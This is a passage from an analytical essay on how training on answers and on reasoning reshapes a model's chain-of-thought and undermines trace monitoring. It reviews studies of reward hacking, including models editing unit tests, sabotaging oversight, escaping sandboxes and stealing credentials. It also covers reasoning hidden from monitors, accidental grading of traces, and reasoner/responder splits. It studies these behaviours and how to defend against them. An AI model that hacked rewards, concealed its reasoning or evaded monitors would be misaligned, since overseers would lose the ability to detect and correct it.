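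The traces were probably unscored, because the graders' instructions were about the code or advice, but the paper doesn't specify whether the graders could see the traces. Even if the traces were unscored, the new roles may not have come from spillover. If playing DAN made insecure code more likely during training, selection through the answer would have reinforced the role.

### When the bad answers are reward hacks

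Developers are more likely to reward cheating by accident than to reward bad advice on purpose. Wang and colleagues tested another model in the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks, because its grader didn't detect when it modified the unit tests. Its misalignment score on their main test was still 0%. But it was more likely than a model trained with a stricter grader to confidently answer questions that required tools it didn't have, and to sabotage oversight when safety checks got in the way of its objective.

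Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) reported that models that learned to hack coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The researchers told the models about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents in earlier training, and then trained them on coding tasks where the hacks worked.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their reward gave a weight of 4 to passing the tests and 1 to the format of the thinking, so it didn't depend on the content of the thinking. The table shows the runs in which models learned about the hacks from documents and then used them.

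| Model | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The misbehaviour was less even than the averages suggest. In the first run, the colleague test contributed 10.8 of the 12.8 points. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than a control model trained on the same tasks with the hacks disabled. The difference was less clear for Olmo 7B, because its control had also become slightly more misaligned. The two gpt-oss models never learned to hack in this setting. The documents had already raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and the larger gpt-oss model before any reinforcement learning.

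In a later and much larger Anthropic study of reward hacking, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew it could hack. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' infrastructure to get an answer key. As it did so, its traces expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. The starting checkpoint never carried out unauthorised attacks. The trained model appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader and no misaligned way to earn a high reward. The researchers don't specify in their post whether any of the training rewards depended on the traces.

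### Open statements and harmless-sounding excuses

In traces like these, the model openly states a bad aim or adopts a bad character. A monitor could catch some of them with little more than a search for "bad boy" or "DAN". Traces that present the bad answer as acceptable, much like motivated reasoning, are harder to catch.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) gives an example of each pattern from models that hid something from a user but had not been through emergent misalignment training. In one trace, the model acknowledged that it was hiding information, planned a cover story and expressed satisfaction when the deception worked. In the other, the model admitted nothing and described the concealment as offering "a different perspective". Both patterns can occur in a single trace. In the one about the request for money, the model found an excuse in its policies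 and then took on the role of DAN.

It is hard to tell which pattern is more common, because Wang and colleagues counted personas but not excuses, and Qi and colleagues describe their model's traces without giving rates. The closest comparison is Khursheed and colleagues' model with a constitution, which gave reasons to set its rules aside before most of its harmful answers. Its earlier training may have encouraged this.

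Golechha and colleagues also found traces with neither pattern. In these, the model tried to solve the programming problem honestly in its trace, then submitted a hack, even though its instructions required its reasoning to be faithful to its output. This happened much more often in a run with a KL penalty of 0.02 than in one with no penalty, although the model hacked at similar rates in both. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

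One possible cause is that the KL-penalised optimum keeps rewarded responses in their original proportions. If the original model was more likely to slip into a hack after honest work than to plan one in writing, training with the penalty would preserve that pattern, while training without it could change the pattern. A stronger penalty might then keep the reasoning traces looking normal while the actions that follow them change. This would make monitoring less effective, even though the penalty had worked as intended.

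### Training on reasoning changes the safety of answers

Training on reasoning can also change a model's answers. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models on worked solutions to maths problems, then gave them harmful requests. After training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the rate of harmful answers rose by about 5 percentage points on average. A control dataset used the same problems but only required the models to copy earlier text. Training on it left the rate almost unchanged, so exposure to maths questions doesn't explain the rise.

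The researchers then varied the reasoning. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite a set of long GSM8K solutions to include habits that save effort, such as looking for easy confirmation of a first answer or following only part of an instruction. A second version removed these habits. By the researchers' account, the habits led to no wrong answers and the text contained nothing harmful, but the two versions had very different effects:

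| Training solutions | Average change in harmful answers | Models that became more harmful |
|---|---|---|
| With effort-saving habits | About +15 points | 8 of 8 |
| With those habits removed | About +2 points | 3 of 8 |

One model, Mixtral-8x7B, accounts for the small average rise in the second row. The solutions in the two versions were similar in length, so longer reasoning isn't the explanation either.

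Changing how a model reasons about arithmetic changed whether it helped with harmful requests. This could be because maths and safety behaviour rely on some of the same weights, and the researchers found that neurons important for safety changed more than control neurons during maths training. But the effect could also come from the reasoning the model writes at test time, since a model that has learned to seek easy confirmation may reason its way to complying. Yan and colleagues found that turning on thinking in Qwen3-32B, with no further training, raised its rate of harmful answers from 8% to 23%. Testing the fine-tuned models with thinking off would help show how much of the change depends on written reasoning.

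According to *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), models trained on long reasoning for maths and science produce more harmful text than their base models, in both their reasoning traces and their answers.

### A changed disposition or a changed trace

If training on answers changes a model's traces, one explanation is spillover through shared weights. Another is that training changes the model's disposition, which the traces then reflect. The two overlap, because a disposition is also stored in those weights, but the altered traces are informative mainly under the second. A model that writes "bad boy persona" because it is about to behave badly is easy to monitor. If training has only made the phrase more common, a reader can infer little from it about what the model will do.

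There is good evidence that a general disposition drives the bad answers. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into many features that people can often interpret. In GPT-4o, one feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. The ordinary model gave misaligned answers when they increased this "toxic persona" feature, and misaligned models misbehaved less when they reduced it.

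They also added the feature to the original model, without any training, and measured how the probability of the example answers changed. The bad advice became more probable, while nearly all the sets of good advice became less probable. Training on bad advice can therefore lower the loss directly by strengthening the feature, which also changes everything else the feature affects.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. Steering with a single feature raised misalignment rates in aligned models to as much as 62% and lowered those in misaligned models to near their original levels. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant internal directions before any misaligned training, so the training doesn't seem to have created them.

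A little further training can also reverse the disposition. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%, even though the model had become misaligned through training on faulty code.

This evidence is mostly about answers. GPT-4o doesn't write a separate reasoning trace, so the steering experiments don't show that the same feature produces DAN in o3-mini's traces. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) examined reasoning more directly and found that activations associated with reward hacking often rose early in a model's trace and stayed high. That fits a disposition already present when the trace begins, but the evidence is correlational.

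The disposition may also depend on the setting. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful chat. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25% of the time when prompted to format its answers as a Python string. Similarly, the reward-seeking model of Qi and colleagues showed its disposition only when there was a grader to satisfy. A developer who samples traces from ordinary conversations could therefore find nothing wrong, even if the traces would accurately reflect the bad disposition whenever it was active.

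Golechha and colleagues' model had learned to hack but showed no sign of it in its reasoning, which is the clearest evidence that a trace doesn't always report the model's disposition. The trace in which o3-mini takes on the DAN persona is also more than a report, since the model seems to argue itself out of its first intention. A changed disposition is probably the best explanation for how widely the bad behaviour spreads, but the trace may not reveal that change.

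We can't tell how well suspicious traces identify bad answers just from how often each occurs. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are misaligned and 20% of its traces mention a bad persona. If the mentions all occur in responses with misaligned answers, a monitor that looks for them catches every misaligned answer. If the two are independent, only 4% of responses have both, and the monitor catches one misaligned answer in five. Wang and colleagues report how often their models misbehaved and how often the traces mentioned personas, but not how often both happened in the same response.

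Researchers could fine-tune a reasoning model on bad answers alone, turn its reasoning back on, and then suppress the persona feature to see whether the traces and answers both return to normal. If the answers recover but the traces remain strange, something other than the persona must have changed the traces. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests whether the gradients of insecure-code examples align with those of the harmful answers that misaligned models later give. The same comparison with sentences from the traces would show which parts of the reasoning the answer updates directly affected.

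## Models whose reasoning was scored compared with models whose reasoning was not

Answer-only training can change traces, but a reward that depends on the trace should usually change them more, because the model can't remove that pressure by answering better. In the earlier example of frank and bland traces, an answer-only reward raised the bland share from 50% to no more than 62%, because the model learned to answer correctly after frank traces too. If a grader also deducts 0.2 from the reward for every frank trace, whatever the answer, the bland share reaches 92% with β = 0.1 and approaches 100% as β goes to 0.

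*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a March 2025 OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, presents evidence that models can learn to hide their thinking when their reasoning is scored. To know how much of the damage comes from scoring the reasoning directly, a developer also needs a similar model whose reasoning was not scored.

### Google's two runs

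Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compares a small training run in which the reward had access to the reasoning with a comparable run in which it didn't. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The first run was not part of any production model. Over that run, features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related terms became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In the run with the reasoning hidden from the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decrease in mentions.

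A monitor that caught only the hacks mentioned in traces would have caught 89% of all hacks at the start of the first run and 64% at the end. The model's use of hack-related terms seems to have fallen more than its disclosure of hacks. If 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end, the number the model mentioned fell about 10%, from 89 to 80. Most of the decline in terms would then have another cause. The model may have described each hack more briefly, or stopped discussing hacks that it considered and rejected.

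Comparing the two runs requires knowing the hacking rate in each, as well as how often the model mentioned hacking, because mentions can stay constant while hacks become more common. If hacks also increased by 26% in the run with hidden reasoning and the model mentioned the same number as before, the share of hacks it didn't mention would have risen from 11% to about 30% without any direct pressure on its reasoning. If hacks didn't increase, that share would have stayed near 11%, and direct pressure would explain nearly all of the rise in the other run.

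With only one run of each kind, the result could also be due to chance. Soubki and colleagues' small models sometimes ended with opposite habits after training on the same reward. A slow indirect effect could be invisible in a small run but large in a production run. Answer-only training can also produce silent hacks. It did so in Golechha and colleagues' runs with a KL penalty, whether the models learned about the hacks from the prompt or from documents.

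Google's result is fairly good evidence that direct pressure on a model's reasoning can suppress mentions of hacking in a short training run, while training only on answers does not. We can't infer a general ratio between the two effects from it.

### Traces scored by accident

Production models provide larger but messier cases. Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error in Opus 4.6's training had exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end. Anthropic's graders had also seen traces from Opus 4, apparently because the company hadn't decided whether to prevent this.

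Redwood Research thinks that someone who inspected the exact grader input for 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance of seeing at least one in 100 is over 99.9%, but if 0.01% are faulty, the chance is only 1%. A more thorough check is to alter a reasoning trace, leave the rest of the response unchanged and see whether the reward changes. A program can run this check on many responses.

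The 8% figure is an upper limit on the share of episodes whose traces could have been scored. It doesn't measure how strongly the scores depended on the traces, because a grader may receive a trace and ignore it. A reader of the Redwood post quotes a statement that graders' exposure to traces was limited to computer use through graphical interfaces, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. The reader suggests checking whether trace controllability differs between these areas and software engineering. A clear difference would be good evidence that the exposure mattered. Finding no difference would be less informative, since the effect could have spread to software engineering through shared weights.

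OpenAI disclosed a similar accident. A new automated system found that graders had read reasoning traces in some of the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. GPT-5.5 wasn't affected. Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's analysis before publication, reported that the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training responses.

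OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It reached this conclusion mainly because giving the graders access to the trace had no easily measured effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the score. The rerun is better evidence than the constant scores, because a score can stay constant over one run if two changes cancel out.

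Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI, saying the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Its remaining worry is about rare content. Suppose a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader marks it down only there. That is 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 responses in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while its other reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same. Even an unchanged model would produce no such mention in 1,000 sampled traces 37% of the time.

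OpenAI staff told Redwood they considered this unlikely but couldn't share why. Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or other concerning things. It also thought the models would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, so suppression would mainly hide evidence about the models' goals.

Small effects are hard to dismiss because production training is so large. Redwood assumes that direct pressure adds up roughly linearly, so many responses that depend slightly on the trace have the same effect as a few that depend on it strongly. It guesses that a run might contain ten trillion tokens. If the grader used the trace in 1% of the 1.5% of responses it scored, the pressure would cover 1.5 billion tokens, which may be more than most experiments on the subject have used. OpenAI responded to this kind of concern with experiments, all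 but one of which applied pressure to more samples than any of the released models had received. The pressure didn't change the properties OpenAI measured. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, but pointed out that others, such as rare admissions of bad motives, might change at a different speed.

These accidents suggest that direct pressure has little effect that current tests can detect when it applies to a small part of training and the grader mostly ignores the trace. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that spillover from training on outputs, or habits inherited from earlier models, had a larger effect than OpenAI's accident. It concludes that developers shouldn't focus too much on hiding traces from graders, since that might not be enough.

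### Greenblatt's explanation for Claude

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, writes in an appendix to Redwood's post on the Anthropic accidents that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning into their traces than OpenAI's models do. He thinks this is largely because Anthropic's training in effect optimises against the trace. He suspects the main cause is that Claude doesn't strongly distinguish the thinking field from the output, and sometimes does its thinking in the output. He doesn't think the accidents are the main cause.

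This could affect the trace in two steps. First, graders can read any reasoning the model puts in its output and mark down a doubt or an awkward remark. The update then changes the thinking field too, because the model treats the output and the thinking field as much the same kind of text. In the earlier "I'm not sure" calculation, the phrase fell to 12% in answers but only to 27% in traces. If the model treated answers and traces identically, it would fall to 12% in both. A developer could hide every trace from graders and still get nearly the same result as if the graders had read the traces.

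Each step has some support. Greenblatt has seen Claude reason in its output, and Redwood Research notes that reinforcement learning on outputs can change reasoning traces. Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments are also consistent with this, since training their student models on short prose summaries shortened the reasoning much more than training them on code did. But none of this measures how much Claude's thinking changed, or how much of the difference between the two companies' models that change explains.

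Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has described a similar problem in newer reasoning models generally. They increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, so the boundary between supervised and unsupervised text becomes less clear. This makes Greenblatt's mechanism more plausible and suggests that it isn't unique to Anthropic.

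Greenblatt himself mentions a rival explanation. Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on example responses to get its reasoning started. If some of these examples come from models that clearly worked something out without writing it in the trace, the new model may learn to do the same on many other tasks. A commenter on Redwood Research's OpenAI review suggests that fine-tuning on traces may also teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even if the traces come from a model that is easy to monitor.

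The accidents might also have mattered more than Greenblatt thinks. His comparison assumes that OpenAI kept its models' reasoning from being graded, and the Redwood post congratulated OpenAI for seemingly doing so. OpenAI later found accidental grading in its own training. Since both companies made the mistake, accidental grading alone is a less obvious explanation for the difference. But the known exposure was larger at Anthropic, where it affected 8% of episodes, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

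Cheng reports that Gemini models, even weaker ones, generally control their traces on request better than OpenAI's models do, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models. Rewarding models based on their traces might explain this, but the companies' models also differ in many other ways, including their pretraining and example data.

Greenblatt thinks that training against traces mostly makes a model less inclined to write down reasoning it doesn't need to write, and does little to improve its ability to reason without writing. If he is right, Claude's traces should be sparse mainly on tasks it can do without writing out the steps, and should still contain the steps on problems that need them. His main guess, that the blurred boundary is the cause, could be tested by teaching one of two copies of a model to keep its reasoning strictly inside the thinking field, then training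 both on the same graded outputs. If the guess is correct, that copy should keep more of its doubts and asides in its traces.

### The declines reported in late 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a large rise in trace controllability. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. Astra also shortened its traces disproportionately when it had information about a monitor and was doing something it shouldn't, which sometimes let it avoid detection by monitors that read only the trace.

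This evasion had limits. OpenAI gave Astra maths problems to solve on the side without alerting a monitor. It could solve them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and actions and knew to look for irrelevant maths always detected the maths. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. Across OpenAI's alignment tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

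The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, that models have less need to write their reasoning down. Without doing so, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model that AISI tested managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning traces when told to, though they still have difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

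The 40-minute figure is uncertain. AISI had warned in Astra's system card that the model might have seen some of the test problems before. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how much these estimates depend on the method. A model's time horizon is how long a person needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. On short-answer tasks, the first estimate for Astra was 150 minutes. It fell to about 19 minutes, with a confidence interval from 8 minutes to an hour, when the researchers added artificial longer tasks to the data. It was 9.2 minutes when they instead removed the benchmarks on which the model's performance didn't vary. Astra fails too few of the existing questions for researchers to locate the point where it starts to fail. Even the lowest estimate is above AISI's 6 minutes for earlier models, but the two figures come from different tests, so the size of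 the jump is unclear.

AISI researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor read only their actions and not their reasoning traces. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, as 凤凰网 reports. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of the episodes, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all of them. The tested version was a pre-release one with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. These results are a reason for concern about oversight, but they are not evidence of how training affects reasoning text.

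### Sorting the causes

Not all of the proposed causes of these declines count as indirect shaping. Some reduce how much a model needs to write, while others change what it tends to write.

| Proposed cause | Likely effect on the trace | Is it indirect shaping? |
|---|---|---|
| Graders that read traces | The model leaves out whatever they penalise | No, it is direct pressure |
| Better prediction after pretraining | The model needs to write less | No, but it weakens what protects the trace |
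| More computation in each pass | The model needs to write less | No, but it weakens what protects the trace |
| Reinforcement learning on answers | Training favours traces that precede rewarded answers | Yes |
| Blurred thinking and output | Training on outputs also changes the thinking | Yes |
| Training on earlier models' responses | The model copies their habits | Only if indirect shaping caused those habits |

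Architecture has received the most public attention. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's looped design alarmed several safety experts. They mainly feared that other developers would copy the technique and extend it until a model's reasoning steps were completely opaque, not necessarily that the design had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Pachocki answered that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

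A factor of two could still matter on some tasks, as doubling the layers did for He and colleagues' small transformers. But Pachocki's figure compares Astra with a much older model, so it doesn't show how much depth OpenAI has added since GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tomek Korbak, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, attributed Astra's decline to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture or direct pressure on the trace. He also reported that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. Pretraining and architecture are already fixed when reinforcement learning starts, so although they may make it easier for a model to learn control over its trace, something in the later training must have produced the rise. This fits OpenAI's lifecycle study.

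If no grader read Astra's traces, indirect shaping is the most natural explanation for the part of the rise that happened during reinforcement learning. The model could have learned to follow instructions in its answers, and this habit could have spread to its reasoning through shared weights. Alternatively, traces that followed instructions closely might have led to better answers, so training would have reinforced them. Korbak also found that controllability correlates strongly with no-trace capability across a few generations of models. This doesn't show which route was responsible, because almost everything developers measure improves from one generation to the next.

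Astra's greater ability to work without a written reasoning trace probably comes mostly from pretraining and architecture. This ability would make a model harder to monitor even if no later training affected its traces. It also makes indirect shaping easier, because training can remove written steps the model no longer needs without lowering its reward.

Inherited habits are the hardest cause to trace, because the effects of direct pressure on one model can pass to the next through generated examples. A developer might fix its graders and train a successor without scoring its reasoning, yet find that the successor still omits things from its reasoning. Redwood Research is moderately concerned that this will make such problems hard to fix. A developer could test for inheritance by comparing successors built from the same pretrained model, some fine-tuned on responses from the affected model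 and others on responses from a model trained before the accident. If the omissions appear only in the first group, and appear before any reinforcement learning, the examples are the likely source.

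## Separate models for reasoning and for answering

Spillover happens because the same weights produce both the trace and the answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed using a separate model for each. He first called the idea Shoggoth and Face, after an online joke that pictures a language model as one of H. P. Lovecraft's monsters wearing a friendly mask. The Shoggoth, or reasoner, reads the question and writes the trace, and the Face, or responder, reads both and writes the answer.

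People and graders tend to reward responses that sound tactful and sure. Separating the models is meant to confine that pressure to the responder. If the reasoning trace contains a plan to flatter the user and the response flatters without revealing the plan, a monitor can compare the two. In a comment on Abram Demski's *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), Kokotajlo describes faithful reasoning as a way to notice when alignment training has failed, so that developers can try again. He doesn't expect the separation to give a model good values.

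*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* describes a later version called Mind + Mask + Paraphraser. The Mind writes a trace, a paraphraser rewrites it in several ways, and the Mask answers after reading the question and one of the rewrites. The developer trains the Mind and the Mask on answer quality and leaves the paraphraser frozen.

### Two sets of weights, two gradients

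*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a mathematical model with the right form, though its purpose is to study how reasoning skills transfer and scale. It treats a response as a reasoning strategy followed by an answer and gives each its own trainable parameters. With a whole trace c in place of the strategy, weights θ for the reasoner and w for the responder, the probability of a response is

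P(c, y | x) = π(c | x; θ) · π(y | x, c; w)

If both models train on a reward R(y), the average reward has one gradient for each set of weights:

gradient for θ = E[V(c) · ∇log π(c | x; θ)]

gradient for w = E[R(y) · ∇log π(y | x, c; w)]

Here V(c) is the average reward that this responder earns after reading c.

With two models, the gradients for trace tokens and answer tokens involve different weights, so the inner product that governs spillover is zero. Training the answering model's weights w leaves the trace's probability exactly unchanged for any step size and any optimiser, because that probability doesn't depend on w.

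Training still selects reasoning traces through their answers when a separate model writes the answers, because a trace gets credit for the answers that follow it. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum contains no term for the model weights, so it gives the same mixture of traces for two models as for one.

A paraphraser makes V(c) an average over the rewrites of c, so a pattern that rewriting destroys can no longer raise the reward. For example, if the reasoner uses "lantern" for one permutation in A₅ and "lamp" for another, a paraphraser that treats the words as synonyms will scramble the code. But a useful paraphraser has to preserve the content of the reasoning, so training can still select for or against any content that affects the reward.

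Separate models also make private codes harder to learn, because the responder has to understand what the reasoner writes. *A Concrete Roadmap* argues that ordinary language is the obvious choice for communication between them. Freezing one of the models would stop it from learning any other code, but if both keep learning, they may develop one together. The roadmap cites experiments by Mathew and colleagues in which two language models were explicitly trained to get hidden messages past a paraphraser and succeeded under enough optimisation pressure.

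### Three ways to train the pair

Suppose half of a reasoner's traces include the remark "I haven't checked this". The responder answers correctly 80% of the time whether or not the trace includes the remark. When the trace does include it, the responder repeats the remark to the user 60% of the time. The full reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.5 if the response contains the remark, so the average reward is 0.5 for traces with the remark and 0.8 for the others.

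If both models train on this reward, the share of traces with the remark falls from 50% to 38% at the KL-penalised optimum with β = 0.5. As β approaches 0, the share approaches 29%. It doesn't approach 0 because the responder learns to leave the remark out, and then the reasoner can write it without lowering the reward. If the responder were frozen and kept repeating the remark, the share would fall to 35% at β = 0.5 and approach 0 as β did.

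This is an argument for training the responder first. If it already leaves the remark out of its answers when the reasoner's training begins, both kinds of trace earn 0.8 and the share stays at 50%. In a single model, the same initial training could change the traces through the shared weights.

A developer could instead reward the reasoner only for correct answers and keep the full reward for the responder. In this example the remark doesn't affect correctness, so its share again stays at 50%. But the two models now have different objectives, and the responder's training can change which traces lead to correct answers. Suppose the responder learns to sound confident by replacing hesitant conclusions with guesses, and is right only 70% of the time after the remark. With that responder held fixed, the remark's share falls to 45% at β = 0.5, because the reasoner gets more reward when it leaves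 the remark out.

A frozen copy of the original responder could keep what the trained responder learns from affecting the reasoner. The frozen copy would write the answers that determine the reasoner's reward, and the trained responder would write the answers that users see. Training would still select for reasoning that leads to correct answers.

The strictest option is to train only the responder, which leaves the reasoner's traces for a given prompt unchanged. In a long conversation the prompt includes earlier responses, so the reasoner may still pick up some of their tone, but the training hasn't changed how it processes them.

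Traces can become less informative about the answers even when training doesn't change them. For example, a reasoner might plan in 20% of its traces to tell the user that a program passed its tests when nobody ran them. At first the responder makes this false claim after 90% of those traces and 5% of the others, so a monitor that looks for the plan catches 82% of the false claims. Training then leaves the traces the same but teaches the responder to give users good news, and it starts making the claim after 50% of the other traces. The monitor now catches only 31% of the false claims.

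For this reason, the responder probably shouldn't be very capable. One defender of the proposal expected it to be "quite dumb" and suggested that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, might be enough. A weak responder is less able to carry out a scheme that isn't in the trace. But it can still make a false claim about tests without scheming, and a long response gives even a weak model room to work things out.

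### The dispute over evasive reasoning

*o1 is a bad idea* objected that o1's training rewards any pattern that improves the answer, including "subtle styles of self-prompting" that a reader might not recognise. Using separate models doesn't remove that problem. Demski argued that the responder is still under pressure to please, and that training teaches the reasoner to produce thoughts that help a deceptive responder, even if nothing rewards deceptive traces as such.

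Demski imagined a developer who trains the pair, discards the responder and then trains the reasoner to behave well on its own. By then the reasoner has practiced working out what will mislead a grader. The final training might remove some of this skill, but he thought some of it could survive and operate without appearing in the text.

Another participant replied that the developer could train only the responder, and that making it more deceptive wouldn't affect the reasoner because the two are separate models. Demski conceded that he had neglected this distinction. Training only the responder sends no gradients to the reasoner, which supports the reply. But the reply answers Demski's objection only if the reasoner is never trained on the responder's results, and developers make reasoners good through reinforcement learning, which can involve such training.

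As Demski describes it, Kokotajlo expects that when both models are trained, the reasoner would plot openly and the responder would conceal the plot. Rewarding the reasoner through the responder's answers could well produce this, since an explicit plan to mislead may help the responder mislead. The reasoner would learn to hide the plan from readers of the trace only if hiding it led to better-rewarded responses, as leaving out the unchecked remark did. Demski granted that the mismatch between an honest trace and a dishonest response would sometimes expose a lie, and that an unreliable lie detector is better than none.

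Kokotajlo and Demski also disagreed about what developers would do with such a discovery. Kokotajlo's case depends on developers changing the training method and trying again. Demski expected companies to do little, because they would have strong financial reasons to carry on. With very low confidence, he thought it right to discourage labs from following OpenAI's example of leaving the trace out of safety training. He preferred to keep models well away from deceptive behaviour throughout training, so that later training would not have even a small skill at deception to build on.

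The defender also argued that a responder too weak to scheme without the trace shouldn't be much of a danger. Demski answered that the pair could scheme together, with the plan in the trace and the concealment in the response. A developer who used the pair to supervise the next model would then face much the same risk as with a single deceptive model. To get around this, he suggested keeping only the examples that looked honest after a check of their traces and training a new system on those.

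That filter would put some direct pressure on the traces, because it selects examples by what their traces contain. *A Concrete Roadmap* argues more generally that even if no reward uses the monitor, a developer who repeatedly fixes the problems it finds will tend to be left with the ones it misses. Demski initially called the split a great science experiment but thought it made little sense as a safety method for deployment. He later updated these views in a discussion with Kokotajlo.

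### Adapters, markers and summaries

Full separation requires two sets of weights, but the sets don't both have to be large. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the main network frozen. One adapter could be active while the model reasons and another while it answers. The two adapters would share no weights, although both would rely on the same frozen network.

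If the response adapter uses hidden states that the network computed for the question and the reasoning trace while the reasoning adapter was active, the answer's probability depends on both adapters. Training on the answer can then change the reasoning adapter. To prevent this, the developer has to either recompute those states with the response adapter active or stop the gradient from flowing back through them.

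Using distinct markers for reasoning and response is a much weaker measure. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that writes its reasoning under the role "assistant/think" and its response under the ordinary "assistant" role. The separate roles give the network a clear cue to behave differently in the two segments. This might reduce spillover, much as less sharing did in the "I'm not sure" example, but the same weights still compute both segments. A clear boundary could also help with the blurring of thinking and output that Greenblatt suspects in Claude.

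Two roles can have separate rewards and still share weights. In *SPICE* (2025), one network plays both a Challenger, which writes problems from a document, and a Reasoner, which solves them without seeing the document. Each role has its own reward and its own advantage calculation, but both update the same weights. SPICE's Reasoner writes both the reasoning and the answer, so the roles differ from the ones Kokotajlo had in mind. The same technique could reward trace tokens only for correct answers, and answer tokens for pleasing answers as well. The pleasing part of the reward would then not select among traces directly, but spillover through the shared weights would still be possible.

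A summariser, like the one OpenAI used for o1, is a second model that runs only after the first has finished. Hiding the raw trace from users removes one reason for direct pressure on it, but both indirect routes remain because a single model still writes the trace and the answer. If a developer scored the summaries and used the scores to train that model, training would also favour traces whose summaries score well.

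| Arrangement | Spillover through shared weights | Selection through the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, both on the full reward | Closed | Open |
| Two models, reasoner on correct answers only | Closed | Open for anything that affects correctness |
| Two models, only the responder trained | Closed | Closed |
| Two adapters on a frozen network | Closed if the response adapter rereads the trace | Open |
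| One model with distinct markers | Open, perhaps weaker | Open |
| One model, trace tokens rewarded for correct answers only | Open | Open for anything that affects correctness |
| One model with a summariser | Open | Open |

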